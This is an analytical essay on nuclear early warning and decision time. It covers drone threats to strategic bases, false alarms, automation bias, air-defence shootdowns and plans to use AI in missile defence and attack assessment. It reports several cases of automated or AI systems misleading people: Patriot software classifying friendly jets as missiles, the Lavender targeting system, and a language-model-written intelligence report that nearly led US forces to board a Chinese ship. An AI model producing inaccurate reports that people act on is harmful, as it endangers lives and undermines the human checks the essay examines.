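American defences against drones are improving from a low base. General Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told the Senate in March that his forces now defeated about a quarter of the drones they detected over military sites, compared with almost none a year earlier. His figures exclude drones that nobody detected. The War Zone's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home* adds that one of his teams had jammed drones over another strategic base, which he did not name. In August someone at a defence conference asked one of his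 generals, Joseph Jarrard, whether the command could defend the country against a swarm launched from inside its borders. According to DroneXL, Jarrard said no and that he lacked the sensors to see one forming.

Later that month, two Strategic Command officials discussed the problem anonymously. One called Spiderweb "utterly eye-opening" and said the command's leaders still talked about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026). The same official said the command was looking for ways to protect its communications and control systems from drones. The other said the command was examining both equipment and policy, including what defenders may do to protect strategic sites. Neither announced a specific programme or a rule change.

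In October the United States sent home all its bombers at RAF Fairford in England, a move that *Suspected Iranian drone plot pushed U.S. to evacuate bombers* (Schifrin, 2026) attributed to fear of an attack. In November American prosecutors charged three men over about 20 alleged plots on behalf of networks aligned with Iran, including one against Fairford (Stassis, 2026, *3 Iranian-backed men indicted in attempted plot on RAF Fairford*). The charges are unproven. The evacuation shows the advantage of learning about a drone attack from police or spies, who can give days of warning when radar might give none.

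### A new danger or an old one?

*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, treats Ukraine's Spiderweb drone attack as a new danger because nuclear threats failed to prevent it. Moscow had long warned that it might answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, and Ukraine attacked them anyway. The low cost is also a concern, because drones worth $600 to $1,000 each destroyed bombers that Russia can no longer build, and many states and armed groups could afford to try the same.

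Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council sees the Spiderweb raid as part of a long history of operations behind enemy lines against airfields. Bombers in the open are easy targets, and shelters or better local defences would help. But a small drone cannot break through the lid of a missile silo or find a submarine at sea, and about four-fifths of Russia's strategic warheads are on land-based and submarine missiles. Missiles on road vehicles and on submarines in port are easier to reach, but a drone raid like Spiderweb still could not come close to disarming Russia or the United States.

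Massa's argument is convincing for the weapons but less so for the systems that support them. Warning radars and radio stations are large, fixed and above ground, and enemies know where they are. The silos depend on radar for a confirmed warning, and submerged submarines depend on radio for their orders. Drones could knock out some of these sites without hitting any missiles, and leaders would then have less evidence for judging any later warning.

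Massa also thinks that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks on nuclear forces, since Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons after Spiderweb. This is good evidence that such retaliation is not automatic. But after the radar strikes, Acton worried that Russia might misread a false alarm while its warning system was damaged. No such alarm is publicly known to have occurred, so Russia's restraint after Spiderweb is weak evidence against that risk.

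## What does a shorter interval do to human judgement?

When warning time gets shorter, officers have to skip the slow checks that they cannot speed up. For example, a radar cannot detect a warhead until the warhead rises above the horizon, and a colleague at another command post needs time to look at his own screens. The decision then rests on the few checks that take seconds.

### Which checks go first

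In Blair's timeline, it takes ten minutes to send the order and launch the silo missiles. A president who wants to launch them before they are hit must therefore decide at least ten minutes before the first warhead lands. The table compares that deadline with the time the checks take, using the past alarms and Wright and Fetter's calculations.

| Weapon | Flight time | Last moment to decide | Checks that come too late |
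|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, ordinary path | 30 min | Minute 20 | Waiting for the impact |
| Orbital weapon, recognised at launch | About 20 min | Minute 10 | Also radar confirmation (minute 15) |
| Submarine missile fired from close by | 12 min | Minute 2 | Also a formal answer from another command (about 3½ min) |

If the flight takes less than ten minutes, the deadline has passed before the missile even leaves the ground.

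With two minutes, officers could still look at the raw sensor data and ask whether the reported attack is of a plausible size and whether the political situation makes an attack likely, but nobody would have reached the president yet. Officers can answer those two questions almost immediately because they rely on what they already believe. For the same reason, their answers are unreliable in a severe crisis, when they expect an attack.

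The deadline applies only to the silo missiles, so a government that is prepared to lose them and retaliate from submarines can keep the slower checks.

### What a second alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why a second sensor is useful. Suppose one sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a calm day is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million calm days, the sensor would almost certainly detect the one real attack, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one calm-day alarm in 10,000 would therefore be real.

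Bayes's rule gives the same answer for any starting point. The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier an alarm is in an attack than on a day without one:

odds after = odds before × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) = odds before × 990

A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the odds fall to about a hundredth of their previous value, because a working sensor misses only one attack in a hundred.

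| Evidence (invented numbers) | Calm day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| One alarm | About 1 in 10,000 | About 50% |
| Two independent alarms | About 9% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | About 1 in a million | About 1% |

If a president launches on the first alarm of the crisis day, there is an even chance that the attack is real. If he waited for the second sensor, that chance would rise to 99.9 per cent if the sensor confirmed the alarm, or fall to about 1 per cent if it didn't.

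The second alarm also matters because nobody knows the true starting chance of an attack. Suppose one adviser puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. After one alarm, the first should put the chance of an attack at about 50 per cent and the second at about 1 per cent, so they would still disagree about what to do. After two alarms, their estimates should be 99.9 and 91 per cent.

All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one false alarm in ten came from a fault that affects both, such as an error in a computer that handles all the data, the probability that two alarms meant an attack would be about 0.1 per cent on the calm day and about 91 per cent on the crisis day. The errors in 1979 and 1980 arose in computers of this kind.

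### Approval without checking

Governments often promise to keep a *human in the loop*, which means that a machine cannot act until a person approves. That person can refuse, but to check the machine they also need independent evidence and time to compare it with the machine's output.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) examines what happens when that time is missing, with nuclear early warning as one of its cases. Supporters of using artificial intelligence (AI) there hope that faster processing of sensor data will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and his co-authors reply that even a very accurate system can produce a rare false alarm, so people would have to verify its reports, which may take up the minutes saved. Such systems can also make mistakes no human observer would make, and their reasoning is hard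 to inspect, which slows the checking further.

They offer no measurements, but Blair's timeline allows a rough test. American warning teams take three minutes to assess a missile report, so an instant assessment would save at most three minutes at that step. On 6 June 1980 NORAD needed three and a half minutes to give a formal answer about a false display, so one check of that kind would use up all the time saved.

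Their other case is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, one source spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to make sure the target was male. The system reportedly got about 10 per cent of cases wrong, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to armed groups, which a check of the target's sex could not have revealed. The account rests on anonymous sources and concerns conventional bombing, where the hurry came from commanders who wanted more targets. Even so, it shows how someone can approve every case while checking almost nothing, which Amoroso and colleagues call a "procedural façade of control".

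They also point to how organisations assign blame. An officer who wrongly overrules the machine will take the blame personally, but can blame the machine after wrongly following it. More time would not remove this incentive to follow the machine, but an officer with little time has less chance of finding evidence to justify overruling it.

### Who trusts a machine too much?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

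Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both errors in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Respondents had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how much testing or training the adviser had supposedly had, and examined how far respondents relied on the advice.

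People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who know a little about AI are overconfident because they do not yet know where it fails. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

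Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real life, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to do the task differently. That is reasonable for the identification itself, but a survey cannot reproduce months of training on one system or the fear of killing people by mistake. The survey also measured people's general background in AI, so its curve does not establish that well-trained crews are safer. A short course on a new warning system could leave an officer with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. Even training does not fully prevent errors, as American Patriot crews relied on faulty identifications in fatal accidents in 2003.

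The experiment also did not test whether time pressure increases automation bias, a claim Horowitz and Kahn took from earlier research. Amoroso and colleagues cite experiments in aviation and other time-critical work. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a mathematical model that assumes stress increases errors of judgement and decision time reduces them, so it cannot confirm either effect. A shorter nuclear deadline would plausibly make officers trust a machine more, but that is an extrapolation from other jobs. A direct test would give trained warning officers the same false report from an AI system, some with two minutes to respond and others with ten.

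### Playing the president

*The Nuclear Biscuit* is a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, built it with Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. Participants are sworn in as president, learn of an incoming nuclear attack and have a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys the American ICBMs.

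According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS), Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. It included one experiment and two controlled observations. In a summary published by SGS, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide in the rational way that American policy assumes.

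*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of her interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when warned that the alarm might be false. Weiner attributes this to people in a crisis falling back on the habits and language of institutions, which leads them to try to protect the missiles before they think about the people who would die.

The two-thirds figure cannot show how many people launched because of the deadline, since it comes without a comparison group that had an hour to decide. Other reasons for caution are that the figure comes from a podcast summary, that the project's page does not give the number of participants, and that Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the simulation. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews,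 which should let other researchers examine the participants' reasons.

The study has little to do with launch crews, whose job is to authenticate an order and carry it out. It is more relevant to presidents, who usually come from civilian politics. But a real president would be speaking with the head of Strategic Command and would know that people would actually die, and it is hard to guess how that would affect the decision.

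### Psychic numbing and overload

Even a leader who knows that an attack is real may misjudge how to respond. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, blame this partly on *psychic numbing*. People recognise danger largely through their feelings, and feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Their earlier chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, opens with a quotation from the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

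*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and chose between continuing it and dropping a nuclear weapon on a city to end it sooner without further American deaths. Among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent chose it, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million.

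The respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. The comparison made 100,000 deaths look moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information does not guarantee good judgement, because respondents gave too little weight to casualty figures even when the figures were explicit.

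The survey's respondents were ordinary citizens, and it involved no incoming attack or deadline, so it cannot show how a shorter warning affects judgement. It is even weaker evidence about crews, who do not choose the targets. It does suggest that how officers present the choices can matter as much as the numbers, and a president with seven minutes has little chance to ask for a different presentation.

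Slovic and Lin also worry about overload, because AI can produce warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. An official may misread even a correct report. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and an anxious official takes this as possible preparation for an attack.

A recent incident shows that a false report can also lead forces to prepare for action. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but did not board it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) traces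 the story to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. People had handled the report at several stages, and they had more time than a missile warning would allow.

### Can preparation make up for lost minutes?

Defenders of the present system can reply that a president does not have to improvise. Planners prepare the options in advance, crews practise carrying them out, and the head of Strategic Command can describe the choice in about a minute. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 support this reply, because trained officers recognised within minutes that the warnings were false.

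In both alarms, though, the evidence that exposed the error was already available. Training can help officers read evidence faster, but a radar still cannot detect a warhead below the horizon. On the crisis day in the invented example, even a perfectly trained president with one alarm faces a 50 per cent chance that it is false.

Prepared options save time but can steer the choice through the *decoy effect*, in which one option makes another look better. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* gives the example of a cinema where the medium popcorn exists mainly to make the large one look like good value. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, warns in the article that merely listing different strikes can make nuclear use more likely. In a survey experiment by Weiner that the article describes, more people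 decided against launching when the list included not launching as an option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner therefore wants every briefing to present "don't launch" as prominently as the strikes. This would take seconds, so it would be worth doing even if presidents are less suggestible than the public.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend training officers to question a machine as well as operate it, and using systems that deliberately slow people down before the gravest decisions. A two-minute pause would fit into a 30-minute flight, but in a 12-minute flight it would use up all the time before the deadline for launching the silo missiles.

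Post makes a more ambitious proposal in NTI's *Risky Business*, that procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council on decisions that are not urgent, such as whether to use nuclear weapons first. He sees little benefit in leaving such decisions to the president alone. But his proposal does not cover a missile warning, when there may be no time to bring those people together.

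The American rule against launching silo missiles until two kinds of sensor have detected an attack is the procedure that protects best against a false alarm. It works under time pressure because officials made the decision earlier, when they had time to think. But when radar detects the attack only after the deadline for launching them, as with an orbital weapon, a president who follows the rule has to accept that the silo missiles may be lost.

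## What happens when air and missile defences must decide in seconds?

Crews who defend ships, troops and cities against aircraft and missiles already have to assess attacks within minutes or seconds, with help from computers. Official inquiries into three of their worst mistakes describe what trained people did with real weapons and very little time, conditions that no survey can reproduce.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

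On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a long-range radar with computers that could track many targets at once. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft. It was approaching at five to six miles a minute and did not answer his warnings. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

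The radar data were accurate. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew believed it was descending at a fighter's speed. One operator picked up a military transponder code that the airliner was not sending and identified the plane as an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because his equipment did not follow the target automatically. An officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else disputed the identification. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

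The inquiry could not explain that report. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a secondary account, gives a plausible reason. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the American jet. If so, the change of track number helped mislead the crew even though the computer's radar data were right.

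Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the errors had decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft heading straight for them as hostile. Crowe was defending his own service, however. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a nearby ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless seconds before the launch, but it was not heading for their ship.

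Crowe recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that the vital data appear together so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrived just before firing.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American fighter during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three airmen (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the crews had learned to trust the software.

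The Board's public summary gives no figure for the time the crews had. The rule used earlier for short ranges gives a flight time of about three minutes for a ballistic missile with a range of 150 km, the most the United Nations allowed Iraq. A battery can track the missile for only part of that time, which is why the designers made the system so automatic.

They had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones. The batteries actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these made up almost a fifth of the 11 targets. As with the hypothetical sensor that was nearly always right, even a very low error rate can account for a large share of targets when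 real attacks are rare.

An operator who doubted the software would have had little to check it against. The electronic system for telling friend from foe worked very poorly, and a battery often had weak communication links to anyone but its own headquarters. The Board recommended repairing the identification system and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and destroyed eight, probably all nine, and none of the missiles caused damage.

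### Ukraine International Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq four hours earlier and expected retaliation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the sequence, mostly from Iranian records:

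| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to his coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:39 | He fires without an answer |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |

An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the records, 43 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, so the general may have meant only the last part of that time.

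Someone had set up the launcher with its direction indicator off by 105 degrees, so the airliner, which was coming from the airport to the south-east, seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator probably took it for a cruise missile. Iran's procedures forbade him to fire without approval, according to Iranian findings quoted by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, but nothing in the launcher prevented him from firing.

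Iran's accident investigators recorded in their *Factual Report* (2020) that air defence coordinators had cleared the flight for departure about 20 minutes before the launch. The Canadian team put much of the blame on commanders, who had kept the airspace open and missed several chances to notice the misalignment as other airliners took off. Canada was not a neutral investigator, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, but Iran's own timeline supports the criticism. Iran indicted ten officials and said it had corrected the faults, but the Canadian team found no explanation of what the military had changed.

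### More automation or less?

The Vincennes case supports more help from computers, because a display that plainly showed the aircraft climbing might have corrected the crew's mistake. The Patriot case supports more human control, although the same automatic procedure stopped the Iraqi missiles. In the Tehran case, a launcher that needed an electronic approval code would have prevented the shot, but a fully automatic one with the same misalignment might have fired sooner.

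In all three cases, other people had information that could have exposed the mistake. The crew of the Sides had judged the airliner harmless, allied air forces knew where they had sent their own fighters, and the coordinators in Tehran had cleared the flight. In June 1980, a telephone call between command posts helped expose a false warning of attack. A working link to someone with separate evidence may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine gives final approval.

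These cases do not show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because investigators studied them only after people had died. Nobody has a comparable count of the times a crew rightly held fire.

### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

Interceptors in orbit would have to fire even faster. The existing American defence against ICBMs tries to hit warheads during the 20 to 30 minutes they coast through space, but decoys can hide them there. Striking earlier, in the *boost phase*, is attractive because the rocket is bright and still carries its warheads. Current ICBMs burn for three to five minutes, and *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) uses a typical figure of about three.

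*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study also chaired by Frederick Lamb, calculated how much time a defence would have against two North Korean ICBMs. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for almost five minutes, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for less than three.

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
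| Computers know where to aim | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful moment to hit it | 285 | 165 |
| **Left for the interceptor's flight** | **220** | **120** |

These timelines leave no time for a human decision. Any pause to check whether the object is really an ICBM gives the interceptor less time to fly. It then covers less distance, so more interceptors must be in orbit to keep one within reach at all times.

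The Society assumes interceptors that accelerate at 10 g to 4 km/s. They lose about 20 seconds' worth of travel while speeding up, so with a flight time of t seconds each can reach roughly

reach = 4 km/s × (t − 20)

Against the Hwasong-18, an interceptor's reach is 400 km with no pause and 280 km after a 30-second pause. The area one interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so the pause roughly doubles the number needed, since (400 ÷ 280)² is about two. The Society's fuller calculation gives slightly more. The next table uses the Society's figures in its first two rows and extends them to a full minute with the simple square rule.

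| Time to decide | One Hwasong-15 | Ten Hwasong-15s | One Hwasong-18 | Ten Hwasong-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 60 seconds (rough) | 800 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With 90 seconds to decide, an interceptor would have only 30 seconds left to reach a Hwasong-18, and no realistic number would be enough.

Even the Society's figures are optimistic, because it assumed perfect reliability and no countermeasures, and left Alaska and the mainland's northern cities undefended. By its estimates, each interceptor would cost about $20–33 million, so allowing 30 seconds for a decision when defending against ten Hwasong-15s would add $30–50 billion. Cheaper launches might cut that by a factor of ten or more, but the pressure to remove the pause would remain. The Society mentions that machine learning might find the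 missile's path sooner. That could give people a few more seconds, though nobody has measured how many.

### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build such interceptors. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield, soon renamed Golden Dome, that would include boost-phase interceptors in space. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* lists 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion. The command promises an initial capability in 2028. The interceptors are also meant to hit coasting warheads and gliders.

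*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) predicts that Golden Dome will be expensive and that Russia and China could easily get around it. The system is meant to defend against attacks from those countries as well as North Korea, so it would face far larger attacks than those in the Society's calculations.

Space Systems Command writes that the defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but its announcement does not mention who would approve a shot. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that might leave less than 90 seconds to respond, and argued that an autonomous response could sometimes carry less risk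 (Finviz, *Pentagon tech chief Emil Michael slams Anthropic*). Ninety seconds is a reasonable figure for the time available to hit a missile while its motors burn, but it cannot be the whole warning, because a missile from China would take about half an hour to arrive.

Michael's remarks came during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful purpose", Fortune reported in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

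The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said when officials asked him about an incoming missile. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* places the exchange in early December 2025 and describes a hypersonic attack. A defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a meeting in January about an ICBM. These may have been two conversations, or one that people remembered differently. According to the official, Amodei answered, "You could call us and we'd work it out," an account that We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’* repeats from The Washington Post.

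Anthropic denies this. A spokesperson told NBC News that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed its models to support missile defence (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). No transcript is public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the parties would have to agree on permission in advance, because nobody could negotiate it in the two minutes an interceptor has.

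### How a mistaken interception could be misread

A mistaken interception might kill everyone aboard an airliner, but a single nuclear warhead over a large city could kill a million people. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) uses the Patriot accidents to ask how much error a government should tolerate when the consequences are so much worse.

Automatic firing is also easier to justify for an interceptor than for a nuclear missile, because a defender who waits too long loses the chance to hit the incoming missile, while a government with submarines at sea can still retaliate hours later.

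The most likely false target for interceptors in orbit is a rocket carrying a satellite. These launches are common, while no country has ever fired an ICBM at another. Analysts may take a few minutes to tell the two apart, but an automatic system would have to decide within about a minute.

If a climbing missile-defence interceptor destroyed a Russian or Chinese satellite, that country's officers might suspect the start of an attack on their satellites. The suspicion would be reasonable, because such interceptors could also be used against satellites, possibly even those in geosynchronous orbit. Soviet and Russian planners have long associated attacks on their satellites with nuclear war.

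Even a correct decision to fire could alarm a third country. The American Physical Society finds that interceptors would have to meet many North Korean missiles hundreds of kilometres inside China, and that any interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. Chinese officers might detect dozens of American weapons suddenly leaving orbit and heading towards their territory, much as in a surprise attack from space. A successful hit could also leave the North Korean missile's warhead intact, and the warhead might then fall short and explode in China or Russia.

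The United States could reduce these risks by allowing automatic firing only during a crisis and only at launches from North Korea. This would endanger fewer satellite launches, but any mistake would happen during a crisis, when Chinese and Russian officers would be most likely to expect an attack.

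## Should AI assess reports of an attack?

Intercepting a missile while its engine burns leaves no time for a human decision. Officers who assess a report of nuclear attack still have a few minutes, and most proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear warning are meant to help them use those minutes better. The work has five parts: detecting a signal, classifying the object behind it, combining reports from different sensors, estimating what the other side intends, and recommending a response.

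Computers have helped assess reports of an attack since the 1950s, when an American air defence network called SAGE began processing radar data. By the 1970s, American warning satellites recognised missile plumes automatically, according to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026). Saltini and colleagues write that a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment now merges the sensor feeds and describes possible threats. Other software shows commanders their response options and the consequences. People still interpret the warning and decide how to respond.

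| Task | What computers do now | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a signal | Raise an alert when readings pass a preset threshold | Notice faulty sensors |
| Classify the object | Recognise plumes, filter radar clutter | Rule out false missile tracks |
| Combine sensors | Merge satellite and radar feeds | Add video, images and intelligence reports |
| Estimate intent | Very little | Predict an adversary's behaviour |
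| Recommend a response | Display prepared options | Generate and rank new options |

In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to remove false missile tracks. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

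The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a broader plan in September 2026. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, its call for proposals, describes software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear on screen within five seconds, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score. The alerts would support a process in which an analyst approves each step, one with a *human on the loop* (someone who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself), or one that is fully automatic.

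*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use their few interceptors. But tools built for conventional war could spread to nuclear warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the Pentagon plans to link nuclear command to a wider military network in which AI interprets incoming data. Hays finds that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

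### Would leaders get more time?

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued in a January 2025 debate that AI could give the president longer to think, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. She said the United States should use software if it can identify a missile and predict its path any sooner. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Neither wanted a computer to decide whether to launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, similarly wants AI throughout the warning system but thinks the president must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

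On Blair's timeline, an instant assessment would save at most three minutes, minus any time officers spent checking it. The president would have up to ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, a real improvement. The difference between DIU's five seconds and two matters to someone aiming an interceptor, but three seconds is less than 1 per cent of the president's seven minutes.

Governments might also use a faster assessment to make faster decisions. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, China's leading military research institute, expect the United States to do this, writing that AI could let it cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The quotation comes from a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

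The 90-second figure is hard to believe as a forecast of how the United States would respond to an attack. Satellites need about a minute to detect a launch. Even if the 90 seconds began after that, the president would have to hear the briefing, choose an option and send the order in less time than Blair allows for sending the order alone. Washington would also have to drop the conference with advisers and the requirement for radar confirmation. Responding faster would also gain it little, because the deadline for launching the silo missiles depends on when the enemy warheads arrive, not on when the president learns of the attack.

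The fear makes more sense if the United States strikes first. Chinese researchers also warn that AI could help American forces find, track and hit China's missiles more quickly. Mobile launchers may move away while an attacker spends half an hour deciding, so a faster decision would help the attacker.

The Chinese estimate could do harm even if it is wrong. If Chinese planners believe Washington can decide in 90 seconds, they have a reason to speed up their own procedures, and American planners may then respond. The president would get the extra three minutes only if the government kept this competition from using them up.

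### Would AI catch false alarms?

Better accuracy may be worth more than speed. Agahi suggests that AI might identify tracks that do not behave like missiles, compare a plume's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that look like a malfunction. The alarms described earlier give a rough idea of how useful these checks would have been, though it is easy to design the right check in hindsight.

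| Alarm | Cause | Would better software have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Old rocket body falling from orbit | Probably, by matching the track to a list of known objects |
| November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Only by comparing the display with the raw sensor data |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip | Yes, but a simple consistency rule would have been enough |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Perhaps, if the training data included such reflections |
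| January 1995 | Real research rocket | Perhaps, if someone had entered the launch notice |

AI looks most useful for false alarms like those of October 1979 and September 1983, when a sensor detected something real and software or operators misidentified it. It looks less useful for the two computer faults. A program trained to recognise the signs of a Soviet attack would probably have confirmed the simulation of November 1979. Any new system must still let officers compare the display with the raw sensor data, as they did then.

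A confidence score can also mislead. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it rates a signal as 99 per cent likely to be an attack. This means the signal is 99 times as likely to appear during an attack as without one. But attacks are far rarer in reality than in the training data. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10 million before the signal arrived, the signal raises it to only about 1 in 100,000. An officer who reads "99 per cent" and has four minutes to act is unlikely to make that correction.

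### Learning from attacks that never happened

In the debate with Mineiro, Scharre asked what data anyone would use to train an AI for nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. He pointed out that self-driving cars have hit parked cars and concrete barriers even though they have huge amounts of real driving to learn from.

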